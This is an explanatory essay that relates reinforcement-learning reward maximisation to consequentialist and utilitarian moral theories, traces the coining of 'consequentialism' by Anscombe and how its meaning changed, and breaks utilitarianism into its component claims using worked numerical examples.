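# Reward Maximisation, Consequentialism and Utilitarianism

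## Moral theories, utility functions and reward: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Consequentialism is a family of moral views on which the rightness of an act depends only on how good the consequences are, either of the act itself or of some related rule or motive. A program trained to maximise reward comes to choose actions for their consequences, which are also what a consequentialist judges actions by. This raises the question of whether the program follows a consequentialist ethics.

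Some writers see a close resemblance between reinforcement learning and consequentialist moral theories, though they differ on which theory it resembles. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learning system is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian", someone who judges each act by the pleasure and pain it causes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Roff and draws the milder conclusion that engineers will probably find it easier to fit machines to moral theories that share the maximising structure than to theories built on rights. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) notes a "striking resemblance" between the reinforcement learning problem and a formal version of rule consequentialism, which assesses whole sets of rules by their results.

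Part of the confusion comes from the word "utility", which has several meanings. Jeremy Bentham and the other classic utilitarians used it for pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists now use it for a number that represents what someone prefers. In machine learning it sometimes means total reward, and *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses the phrase "aggregate reward, aka utility". So "this agent maximises utility" can be a claim about happiness, preference or a training signal, and evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for another.

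### The right, the good and a promise

Moral philosophers distinguish whether an act is right or wrong from whether something, such as an outcome, is good or bad. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, add that goodness comes in degrees and has a neutral point, while an act is simply right or wrong. Much of the disagreement between moral theories is about how rightness and goodness are related.

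In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) used an example to argue against G. E. Moore's view that acts are right when they produce the most good, of whatever kind. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone to whom the agent has promised nothing, and that all other effects are equal in value. The encyclopedia entry *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* gives a version in which Ted has promised to help Ed with his harvest, then finds that he would do one unit more good by helping Belinda with hers.

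A consequentialist compares how good the two outcomes are, but consequentialism alone does not rank them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* points out, someone could hold the absurd view that we must cause as much suffering as possible and still be a consequentialist. An egoist, who counts only his own interests, could be one too. If only Ross's units matter, Ted should go to Belinda. If a broken promise is also bad in itself, going to Ed may be better. A rule consequentialist would look for the general rule about promises that has the best results, and might well tell Ted to keep his word. But no consequentialist can say that Ted must help Ed simply because he promised, without appealing to how good any results are.

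Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally, and holds that the right act is the one that maximises it. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. (The theory combines several separable claims, but this summary is enough for Ted's case.) If the units measure welfare, Ted should help Belinda, because doing so produces one more unit. Ross fairly sets out the utilitarian reply that other effects are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in promises and breaking one weakens it. If these effects are worth x and y, keeping the promise is worth 1,000 + x and breaking it 1,001 − y, so keeping it is better when x and y together exceed one. Ross answered that if Belinda's harvest were worth slightly more than 1,000 + x + y, breaking the promise would again be slightly better. He also imagined two men dying alone together,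 one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it would not affect general confidence in promises, but Ross thought the duty to keep it remained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that, for a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong only because of its later effects on people, not because someone promised.

Deontologists deny that an act's rightness depends only on how good its results are. They think Ted's having made a promise matters in itself, but they disagree about how much. On Kant's view, as Ross presents it, the duty to keep promises allows no exception for relieving distress, so Ted should go to Ed even if the alternative would produce 1,001 units of good, or a million. Ross found this too rigid. He held that a promise creates a *prima facie* duty, which settles what to do unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. He would miss an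 appointment with a friend to prevent a serious accident, but one extra unit of good is nowhere near enough to justify breaking a promise. Ross offers no formula for weighing duties and does not believe there is one.

Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what an honest, fair and sensible person would do in Ted's place. A trustworthy person does not reconsider a promise whenever a slightly better use of the afternoon turns up, so Ted willingly helps Ed. Ross remarks that fidelity in the strict sense is a disposition to fulfil promises "because we have made them", though he thought that duty concerns acts and not motives. This approach does not specify how many units would release Ted from his promise, so he needs judgement. Gabriel suggests that a machine might learn good conduct by imitating a moral expert, if such a person exists and can be reliably identified, which he calls the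 crux of virtue ethics.

### Utility as a measure of preference

Decision theory, by contrast, is about how to choose coherently when you are unsure what will happen. It starts with an agent's preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions on them. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A. If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, numbers can represent them, with higher numbers for preferred options. These numbers are called utilities, and so far only their order is meaningful.

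Decision theorists use gambles to measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities measure the relative strengths of her preferences.

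The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In orthodox decision theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the example of whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it is better to take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but it would be better to leave the umbrella. Leaving it would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it.

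Decision theory is a minimal account of rationality that leaves open which desires are appropriate. Preferences need not be selfish. A person can prefer giving to charity over lavish dinners, and her utilities will reflect that. If Ted cares most about being a man of his word, helping Ed has the higher utility for him, even though it produces one unit less welfare. If he cares most about total welfare, helping Belinda has the higher utility. Both preferences are consistent with decision theory. Ted's utilities and Ed's are on separate scales, so comparing them or adding them together, as a utilitarian wants to do with welfare, requires further assumptions.

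### Reward, return and policy

In reinforcement learning, the chooser is a program. For example, it might control a harvesting robot that could work for Ed or for Belinda. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, including its location, its battery level, the weather and which farmer has booked it. An *action* is something it can do next, such as driving to Ed's field. After each step it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, such as one point for each tonne of grain it brings in. The *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted, so that a point next month counts for less than a point today.

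Training adjusts the policy to raise the robot's expected return. The best policy may include steps that earn no reward, as when the robot recharges for an hour and then works all afternoon. Because a policy covers every state the robot might meet, training amounts to a search for a good general rule, which is why it resembles rule consequentialism.

If the robot gets a point per tonne and Belinda's field has slightly more grain, training pushes the robot towards Belinda's field. If the designers add a heavy penalty for missing a booking, training pushes it towards Ed's. The designers can use the same learning method in both cases and change only the reward.

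Knoks and Slavkovik observe that textbooks often present the reward as if it were the agent's own interest, and they accept this for the sake of argument. An action is then good for the agent if its reward is positive, and right for the agent if it belongs to the best policy. They treat morality as a separate domain, so an action can serve the agent's interest best and still be morally wrong. One of their examples is Cake or Death, a toy problem by Abel and colleagues, in which the program does not know which of two situations it is in. In one, baking a cake gives a reward of 1, and in the other, killing three people gives a reward of 3. The best policy is to ask first and then take whichever action is rewarded. Abel and colleagues described the rewards as a "true" ethical utility function, perhaps as a joke, but this label does not affect the calculation.

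The definition of reward also does not make it a feeling. Roff's word "hedonistic" depends on treating reward as the counterpart of pleasure and pain, a comparison that is common among researchers in the field but loose. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 discussion between the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas on how reward differs from pleasure and pain, as when an athlete puts up with painful training to reach a later goal. They did not agree on the exact relation.

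### Standards, methods and descriptions

A criterion of rightness is a standard for what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method an agent uses to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with golf. The laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight, but golfers need not calculate forces before they swing. Most utilitarians likewise treat the principle of utility as a criterion of rightness that people need not apply each time they choose. Bentham did not expect anyone to work through his calculus of pleasures before "every moral judgment", and Henry Sidgwick wrote that people need not consciously aim at what makes their acts right.

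Ted may do best by the utilitarian criterion if he keeps promises out of habit and never counts units, because people who calculate case by case often miscalculate. This may be the best habit he could have, even though it leads him to an act that is wrong by the criterion on the one afternoon when Belinda's harvest is worth a unit more.

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction against critics who dismissed the theory as impossible to apply. Roff thinks the distinction fails, and that the most coherent utilitarianism uses the principle as both criterion and procedure, much as she thinks a learning system does. She relies mainly on an old charge that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism. But rule utilitarians change the criterion itself, holding that an act is right if it follows the best rules. Ted's habit does not change the criterion, so the charge does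 not apply to him even if it is sound.

Decision theorists make a similar distinction. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, and rational people need only choose as if they maximised it. In reinforcement learning, training uses the return to tell better policies from worse ones. The finished policy may be just a table that lists an action for each state, which a program can follow without forecasting any consequences. Other systems search through possible futures before they act.

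Saying how one ought to act also differs from saying how a person or a machine does act. Economists have used expected utility theory for both. It often fails as a description, since real people depart from it in many situations, but this does not settle whether they should follow it. Utilitarianism is a normative theory, so it would not be refuted if nobody maximised welfare. "This system maximises reward" is a description, and an experiment could show it to be false. Gabriel relies on the same distinction when he argues that a machine cannot become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because people can be mistaken.

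Calling a trained system a utilitarian is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the system behaves as utilitarianism prescribes, that it chooses actions by estimating welfare, or that it accepts the greatest total welfare as the standard of right action. According to AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment*, a machine built to act in accordance with a moral theory does not thereby make moral judgements. If the harvesting robot turns in at Belinda's gate, that is slight evidence that it behaves as utilitarianism prescribes. To show that it estimates anyone's welfare, we would have to look inside the program, and it is much less clear what would show that it accepts a moral standard.

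## Where the word "consequentialism" came from and how its meaning changed

Philosophers argued for more than a century about the view that results alone make acts right, usually calling it utilitarianism, before anyone called it "consequentialism". Elizabeth Anscombe, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the newer word in 1958 as a term of abuse, and she applied it to a slightly different group of philosophers than it covers today. She included Ross, although he had used his example of the promise to argue against such views, and left out John Stuart Mill, the best-known utilitarian after Bentham.

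### Before the word existed

Mill separated the general view from its utilitarian version in his 1838 essay "Bentham", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* confirms. He wrote that the morality of actions depends on the consequences they tend to produce, and he called this "the doctrine of rational persons of all schools". He thought utilitarians were distinctive only in claiming that pleasure and pain are the sole measure of those consequences. The general view is roughly what we now call consequentialism. Mill did not name it, perhaps because he thought every sensible person already held it, though Kant did not. He also warned in the essay that happiness is too complex and indefinite a goal to aim at directly. He thought people need secondary principles and have to appeal to the ultimate one only when these conflict.

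Like Mill, Henry Sidgwick measured outcomes by pleasure and pain. He held that the right conduct is whatever produces the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, taking into account everyone it affects, as Skelton (2019) explains in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*. G. E. Moore, whose view Ross later attacked, gave up this measure in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that friendship and the experience of beauty are good in themselves, and that enjoying something evil or ugly is bad in itself, however pleasant. Hastings Rashdall had a similar theory. In *Rashdall, Hastings*, Skelton (2016) quotes his claim that acts are right or wrong depending on whether they tend to promote the most general good.

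In 1907 Rashdall called utilitarianism without the hedonism "ideal utilitarianism". This was the first use of the phrase, according to BLTC Research's *Ideal Utilitarianism*, an entry from the *Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy*. The drawback of the name was that it stretched "utilitarianism" to cover theories that do not rank outcomes by welfare alone.

By 1914 the general view had a descriptive name, though not yet one ending in "ism". In *The Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics*, C. D. Broad began by observing that almost everyone connects rightness with good results in some way. People say that you must never do evil that good may come, but they do not shun their dentists "as moral lepers" for causing pain in order to do good. They disagree about whether anything besides consequences matters, and about whether the actual or the probable consequences count.

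Moore had judged acts by their actual results. On his view an act is right if no alternative would have had better results, even if nobody could have foreseen them. Blaming someone is a separate act with its own results, so it may be wrong to blame a person who has acted wrongly. Bertrand Russell preferred to say that an act is right if, on the agent's information, it is probably the one with the best results. Broad thought this was ambiguous, because the likeliest result of one act may be better but less probable than the likeliest result of another. To put numbers on his example, suppose that the first result has a value of 10 and a probability of 0.5, while the second has a value of 6 and a probability of 0.8. Multiplying value by probability favours the first act, by 5 to 4.8, but Broad saw no reason to regard this product as "a measure of anything in the world". Decision theorists now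 use the same multiplication to calculate expected utility.

Broad's own definition counted more than results. He proposed that an act is right if the total value of the universe, past, present and future, will be at least as great as with any alternative. This allows motives to count, because a motive is part of the universe. William Pitt may have been right to finance a war with loans, despite the bad results, because his motives were good. Torquemada, the Spanish inquisitor, also had good motives, but his actions had such bad results that they were almost certainly wrong. The right act still maximises value on this definition, but the total includes things that are not effects of the act. Anscombe later objected to philosophers who counted the intrinsic value of acts alongside their results.

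In *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, Broad (1930) contrasted "teleological" and "deontological" theories, terms that students still learn. In a teleological theory, the rightness of an act always depends on its tendency to produce results that are good or bad in themselves. In a deontological theory, some kinds of act are always right, or always wrong, in certain circumstances, whatever their consequences. Bentham had earlier coined "deontology" for the study of duty in general, and the German philosopher Friedrich Paulsen had called results-based theories "teleological" in 1889.

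Broad pointed out that even a deontologist has to mention some consequences. To lie is to make a statement intended to produce a false belief, and a false belief is a consequence. But someone who thinks lying is always wrong can condemn a lie on that basis alone, while a utilitarian needs to know what else will follow. Broad also thought that most actual theories were mixtures. Sidgwick was a hedonist, but he accepted for their own sake some principles about how to distribute happiness, so his theory was slightly deontological.

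Vallentyne (1987), in *The teleological/deontological distinction*, wrote that later philosophers had come to treat the distinction as the fundamental way to classify moral theories. He argued that no single classification is fundamental, and that it matters more whether a theory makes rightness depend solely on goodness. Jens Timmermann's *What's Wrong with 'Deontology'?* proposes giving up the word "deontology". He argues that philosophers now define it only as the opposite of teleology or consequentialism, so it does not pick out a distinct class of theories.

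### Anscombe's argument

Anscombe came to the subject through a pamphlet she wrote in 1956 to protest Oxford's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the use of atomic bombs against Japan. She thought the moral philosophy taught at Oxford made it hard for her colleagues to see that Truman had killed innocent people, not merely signed a piece of paper. In *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, Cremaschi describes her 1958 article as expanding on the pamphlet's conclusions.

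In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) argued that the differences between the well-known English moral philosophers from Sidgwick onwards were of little importance. She traced what they had in common to Sidgwick's claim that not intending a foreseen effect of your action does not make you any less responsible for it. Sidgwick defined intention so broadly that a person intends every consequence they foresee. Anscombe thought this definition was obviously wrong, but she saw that the claim about responsibility could survive without it.

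She tested this claim on a man who is responsible for maintaining a child. It would be bad for him to stop either because he no longer wanted to pay or in order to force someone else to do something, even something admirable. Now suppose he must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end his support for the child. According to Sidgwick, he would be as responsible for this loss as if he had ended the support on purpose. So he has to weigh abandoning the child against doing the disgraceful thing. Since the disgraceful thing may well be less vicious than deliberately abandoning a child, he will be inclined to do it.

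Anscombe argued that once the man reasons this way, he can reasonably consider only what will happen, and not how bad each act is in itself. If he reasonably expects no great harm, he can do something much more disgraceful than abandoning the child. If he turns out to be mistaken, he can excuse himself by showing that he did not foresee the harm. Anscombe held instead that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions, get no credit for the good consequences of those actions, and are not responsible for the bad consequences of their good actions.

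She coined the word for the view that marked Sidgwick and every English academic moral philosopher after him. She thought it plausible that Sidgwick's move explained how this "consequentialism, as I name it" differed from "old-fashioned Utilitarianism". People would once have regarded the thought that a disgraceful act might turn out for the best as a temptation, but philosophers had now given it a respectable place in their theories.

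The argument does not justify its step from responsibility to rightness. The man could accept full responsibility for the child's loss and still think the disgraceful act is bad in itself, apart from its results. He would then have two bad things to weigh, so he would not be caring only about results. Judging acts by their results also does not commit anyone to Sidgwick's claim. Moore treated blame separately from rightness, so he could consistently blame people more for harm they intend than for harm they merely foresee, if doing so had better results. Anscombe's point about excuses does not affect Moore's account of rightness, because for him an act that turns out worse than an alternative is wrong even if nobody could have known it would.

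Anscombe did not count Mill as a consequentialist, because he did not think people should calculate the consequences of a particular murder or theft. As she read him, if an act falls under a principle that is justified by its usefulness, people must follow the principle. They should calculate only when no principle applies or when several conflict. She called this position stupid, because one can describe almost any act in a way that brings it under several principles.

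Anscombe's term also covers Ross, who thought that promises matter apart from their results but that any *prima facie* duty can give way to a weightier one. In a footnote, she conceded that he and other Oxford philosophers distinguished the consequences of an act from its intrinsic value, and so appeared not to be consequentialists. But they did not hold that getting an innocent man condemned is too grave for the national interest ever to outweigh, so she concluded that their distinction "is of no importance."

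So Anscombe cared most about whether a theory forbids some acts absolutely. She associated such prohibitions with what she called the Hebrew-Christian ethic, which forbids killing the innocent, treachery, idolatry and adultery, whatever the consequences. She claimed that every well-known English moral philosopher since Sidgwick had a theory incompatible with this ethic. She qualified this claim slightly for R. M. Hare, a leading Oxford philosopher of the time. She thought he would allow a man to make never killing the innocent his supreme principle, but could not say that someone who chose differently was in error.

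### What she meant, and whether her history is right

In Anscombe's article, "consequentialism" could therefore mean Sidgwick's claim about responsibility, the claim that the right act is the one with the best consequences, or the claim that good enough consequences could justify any kind of act. The *Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy* gives the first as the original meaning and the second as the modern one.

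In *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe*, Sandis (2020) says it has become fashionable to claim that Anscombe meant something rather different by "consequentialism" from what philosophers mean today, and gives Cora Diamond, Roger Teichmann and Rachael Wiseman as examples. Against them, he points out that Anscombe described the philosophers after Mill as holding that the right action is the one with the best possible consequences, and that most consequentialists today would endorse this description of their view.

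But Sandis then concedes much of what he disputes. Ross thought that considerations of justice or honesty could outweigh a greater good, so he did not believe that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. If Anscombe had meant only that belief by "consequentialism", she could not have called Ross a consequentialist. Sandis cites a distinction by Mary Geach, Anscombe's daughter: someone can believe that consequences might justify even the worst kind of act without believing that the best consequences always settle what is right. Anscombe's treatment of Ross makes sense only if she meant the first, weaker belief. The word's meaning has therefore changed, even though her article also contains a sentence that would suit a modern textbook.

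Her history is also open to question. Cremaschi calls the dramatic change she saw between Mill and Sidgwick "a piece of fiction". He argues that Bentham had already allowed desirable results to justify disgraceful acts, and that the Cambridge philosopher William Whewell had criticised him for it. On this account, Mill was retreating under Whewell's attack when he presented utilitarianism as a justification for ordinary moral rules, not preserving an older and stricter doctrine. Cremaschi thinks it unfair to blame Anscombe for missing this, because historians recognised the controversy's importance only later.

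Sandis questions how far Mill differed from his successors. Mill wrote that it may be a duty to steal food or medicine to save a life, or even to kidnap the only qualified doctor. In such cases, he said, we say that what is usually just is not just in this case, rather than admit that justice has given way to some other principle. This preserves the rule that nobody may act unjustly, but only by letting the needs of the case help to decide what counts as unjust. It is therefore not clear that Mill's rule was a real limit on what people may do, as Anscombe took it to be.

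Cremaschi is less convincing about Sidgwick and Ross. He suggests that Anscombe relied on an early edition of Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* and overlooked later changes. But in the passage he quotes from the seventh edition, Sidgwick still counts all foreseen consequences as part of the intention and denies that we can evade responsibility for them by pleading that we did not want them. Cremaschi also argues that Ross was discussing only the risk of convicting innocent people by mistake, which any system of punishment brings. Yet in the lines he quotes, Ross says that the duty not to punish the innocent may "have to give way" to the public interest, which is very close to the view Anscombe attributed to him.

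Cremaschi has a better reply to Anscombe's fear of where consequentialist reasoning leads. Sidgwick worked out rules for the conduct of war by comparing amounts of "mischief", the sort of calculation Anscombe condemned. Cremaschi argues that these rules protected civilians at least as well as those of Francisco de Vitoria, a theorist in the just war tradition she was defending. This does not answer her objection in principle, since Sidgwick's rules could change if the amounts of mischief changed.

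### From insult to label

There seems to be no documented use of "consequentialism" before 1958. Women in Parenthesis' *Elizabeth Anscombe Consequentialism article for teachers* (2021) credits Anscombe with inventing the term, and Dot Wordsworth, who writes about language for *The Spectator*, also dates it to Anscombe's 1958 article. Anscombe's phrase "as I name it" suggests she believed the word was new. She had already used "consequentialists", in quotation marks, in her footnote about Ross three pages earlier.

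She meant the word as a criticism, and wrote that consequentialism was necessarily "a shallow philosophy". She argued that someone who believes in divine law can deal with a borderline case by asking whether the act would be murder. This may stretch the prohibition in borderline cases, but clear cases of murder remain forbidden. Consequentialists have no such prohibition, and she thought that in practice they took their standards from the society around them. She did not want to argue with anyone who considered it an open question whether to have an innocent man executed, because "he shows a corrupt mind". *On Consequentialism* (Cargile, 1969), an early article with the word in its title, has that sentence of hers as its abstract.

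The modern sense dates from about the same time. According to the *Penguin Dictionary*, philosophers have used the word for a theory of right and wrong since the late 1960s, and before that they commonly said "utilitarianism". The new word gave them a way to describe people like Moore and Rashdall. Anthony Quinton's *Utilitarian Ethics* (1973) reserves "utilitarian" for those who measure consequences by pleasure and pain, so Moore and Rashdall, "although consequentialists", are "not really utilitarians at all". Philosophers now had separate names for the two ideas that Mill had separated in 1838.

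Another 1973 book, *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, contains both the old usage and the new. J. J. C. Smart, who defended utilitarianism, still called Moore an ideal utilitarian. Bernard Williams, who criticised it, used "consequentialism" for the general view and treated utilitarianism as the version concerned with happiness. Williams also argued that consequentialism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. Anscombe's account had started from responsibility, but Williams treated this claim about responsibility as following from the theory rather than defining it.

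By the 1980s philosophers could use the word without taking sides. Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) describes a standard form of the view, in which one ranks states of affairs impersonally from best to worst and then brings about the best one available. Scheffler took this theory seriously but did not fully accept it, because he thought people may sometimes give extra weight to their own projects. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit stated its central claim as a single moral aim, that outcomes be as good as possible. Sandis writes that the view's major proponents quickly reclaimed Anscombe's pejorative as "a badge of honour". Outside philosophy the word can still be an insult, and Wordsworth's column calls consequentialism a "philosophical fallacy".

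The change of meaning also changed who counts as a consequentialist. Thomas Hurka's *Common Themes* (2014) lists Sidgwick, Rashdall and Moore as consequentialists, and Ross and Broad as deontologists. Ross no longer counts as a consequentialist because his duty to keep promises does not rest on good results. Mill now does, because the authority of his secondary principles comes from the happiness they promote.

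Usage is still not fully settled. The *Penguin Dictionary* notes that some writers now reserve "utilitarianism" for consequentialists who value only pleasure, while others apply it to those who value welfare or the satisfaction of preferences, or to those who insist on the best outcome rather than a good enough one. "Consequentialism" has also acquired a technical sense in decision theory, and some writers on AI use it for any system that selects actions by their predicted results.

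## The separate claims that make up utilitarianism

Classic utilitarianism, the theory of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, combines many separate claims. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong lists eleven and notes that most pairs are logically independent, so a person can accept one and reject the other. Many later theories arose when critics attacked a particular claim and some utilitarians gave it up. These utilitarians often called the new theory consequentialism, so that objections to the old one would not count against it.

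To see what each claim contributes, suppose Ann has inherited a cottage. She can give it to Ben, share it with Ben and Cal, or keep it for herself. Her choice affects nobody else, and the figures for each person's welfare include all its effects.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: give it to Ben | 0 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 6 |
| Y: share it | 4 | 9 | 4 | 17 | 7 |
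| Z: keep it | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 4 |

A classic utilitarian would tell Ann to give the cottage to Ben, because X has the highest total. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is a poor guide here because two of the three people are better off under Y than under X. Moving from X to Y would gain Ann and Cal only 7 units between them, while Ben would lose 16.

Sinnott-Armstrong's claims fall into five groups, and each claim has opponents who may keep many of the others.

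| Group | Claim | What it says | A view that rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes acts right | Consequentialism | Rightness depends only on consequences | Ross's theory of *prima facie* duties |
| | Evaluative consequentialism | It depends only on how good they are | The duty to maximise goats in Texas |
| | Actual consequentialism | Actual results count, not foreseen or likely ones | Expected-value consequentialism |
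| | Direct consequentialism | The results of the act itself count | Rule consequentialism |
| What is good | Hedonism | Only pleasure is good and only pain is bad | Moore's pluralism |
| How goods add up | Aggregative consequentialism | The value of an outcome depends on the values of its parts | Holistic consequentialism |
| | Total consequentialism | The total matters, not the average per person | Average utilitarianism |
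| Whose good counts | Universal consequentialism | Everyone's good counts | Egoism |
| | Equal consideration | Similar benefits matter equally, whoever gets them | Prioritarianism |
| | Agent-neutrality | An outcome is no better or worse from the agent's point of view than from an observer's | Agent-relative consequentialism |
| How much is required | Maximising consequentialism | Only the best will do | Satisficing and scalar consequentialism |

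### Results, expectations and rules

Suppose Ann does not know whether Ben would like country life, and giving him the cottage is equally likely to bring him 25 units of welfare or none. The expected total for X is then 0.5 × 25 + 1 = 13.5, and a consequentialist who goes by expected value would choose Y. If Ann gave Ben the cottage anyway and he loved it, a consequentialist who goes by actual results would say she had acted rightly.

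Portmore's handbook chapter *Consequentialism* gives a more striking case. Floodwater threatens a hundred miners, who are all in one of two shafts, but Carmine doesn't know which. Closing the first gate will save all of them if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second will do the reverse. Closing the third will save ninety of them in either case. Carmine knows that closing the third gate cannot have the best outcome, yet we would blame her for gambling on either of the others. Those who judge acts by their actual results can reply that they are stating what makes an act right, not how to choose or whom to blame.

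Other positions fall between these two. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a family in which three people each feed rotten meat to a child, who falls ill. Bob would have noticed the rot if he had been attentive. Carol notices it but hopes it will do no harm. Their son Don does not know that rotten meat is dangerous. If only intended consequences count, none of them acts wrongly. If foreseen consequences count, Carol acts wrongly. If foreseeable ones count, Bob does too, and if likely ones count, all three do.

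Rule consequentialists reject a different claim, that an act's own results determine whether it is right. Suppose Ann promised her dying aunt, who left her the cottage, that she would never give it away. Nobody else knows about the promise, so the welfare figures stay the same, and a classic utilitarian still favours X. A rule consequentialist asks which code of rules would have the best results if people generally accepted it. That code probably includes a rule about keeping promises, and if the rule makes no exception for cases like Ann's, X is wrong despite its higher total. Motive consequentialists similarly judge acts by reference to the motives that have the best results.

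The test is what happens when people *accept* a rule. If the test were instead what happens when everyone complies with it, "keep your promises, except when breaking one would do more good" would always do at least as well as "keep your promises", and rule consequentialists would end up recommending the same acts as everyone else who maximises the good. Portmore credits Brad Hooker with showing that the acceptance test avoids this. Teaching a complicated or very demanding rule to each new generation has drawbacks that can outweigh the benefits.

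Critics then say it is incoherent to care about producing the most good yet forbid people to produce it. Hooker replies that his theory does not rest on a commitment to maximising the good. He defends it because it is consistent and fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do. This answers the charge of incoherence, but the theory then draws support from the same convictions about promises that deontologists appeal to. Ann might also ask why her act should be wrong because other people tend to misjudge such cases, if she knows she has not misjudged hers. Rule consequentialists can reply that it is arrogant to think oneself less prone to mistakes than other people.

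Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* defines consequentialism as the claim that one should do the act with the best consequences, so rule utilitarians reject consequentialism in this sense.

### What makes an outcome good

Hedonism, as it appears on Sinnott-Armstrong's list, combines two claims. One is that a person's welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. The other is that nothing except welfare is good in itself. People who reject hedonism may reject either claim or both.

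Robert Nozick's experience machine is an objection to the first claim. People on the machine believe that they are spending time with friends or winning Nobel prizes, and they enjoy it as much as if it were real. If Ben's 25 units of pleasure came from such a machine, a simple hedonist would see no loss, but many people think that Ben would be missing something. Preference utilitarians can explain why, because they measure welfare by how far people get what they want, and Ben wants a real home. But people sometimes want things because they are mistaken, like a man who wants to drink a glass of acid because he thinks it is beer. Limiting the theory to informed desires excludes his desire, though perhaps not that of someone who wants above all to learn to write as small as possible. Some hedonists answer Nozick by valuing being pleased *that* something is so. In this sense, a mother can be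 pleased that her daughter got good grades only if the daughter really got them.

Moore rejected the second claim, because he counted beauty and knowledge as good in themselves. A pluralist of this kind could also count broken promises as bad in themselves. If each one makes an outcome worse by 10 units, X is worth 26 − 10 = 16, while Y is still worth 17 and Z 16, so Ann should share the cottage. She is still choosing the best outcome, but welfare is no longer the only thing that makes outcomes good.

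Pettit (2024) argues in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* that consequences include everything an agent brings about by acting, whether or not the act causes it. On this view, the broken promise is a consequence of giving Ben the cottage, though that may seem odd because giving it to him is breaking the promise. Ann brings about the broken promise by giving him the cottage, given what she told her aunt.

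A side constraint against breaking promises also rules out X. If Ann then does as much good as she can within the constraint, she chooses Y, just as the pluralist does. To separate the two views, suppose that two of Ben's cousins have each promised to find him a place of his own. If Ann gives Ben the cottage, he will release them from their promises. Otherwise both will break them, so Ann can now prevent two broken promises by breaking one. X is worth 16 as before, but the cousins' broken promises lower Y to 17 − 20 = −3 and Z to 16 − 20 = −4. The pluralist therefore tells Ann to break her promise, which the constraint still forbids.

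Treating broken promises as worse only strengthens the case for X. If each one counts as −1,000, X is worth −974 and Y −1,983. Portmore makes the same point about murder. However bad murder is, two murders are worse than one if everything else is equal, so a theory that ranks outcomes the same way for everyone will permit one murder to prevent two others. A consequentialist could match the constraint by giving Ann's own promises extra weight in a ranking that applies only to her, but that would mean giving up agent-neutrality.

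### Adding up welfare

Even people who agree that only welfare matters may disagree about how to get from three people's welfare to the value of an outcome. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. Broome writes the utilitarian formula as

G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …

where G is the value of the outcome and each g is one person's welfare. The prioritarian formula is

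G = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + f(g₃) + …

where f is a strictly concave function, so that each extra unit of welfare adds less value than the one before. The square root is a function of this kind. If Ann shares the cottage instead of giving it to Ben, her own welfare rises from 0 to 4, which adds 2 to the sum of square roots. Ben's falls from 25 to 9, which takes away 2. Ann's 4 units therefore count for as much as Ben's 16. Cal's rise from 1 to 4 adds another 1, so Y wins by 7 to 6.

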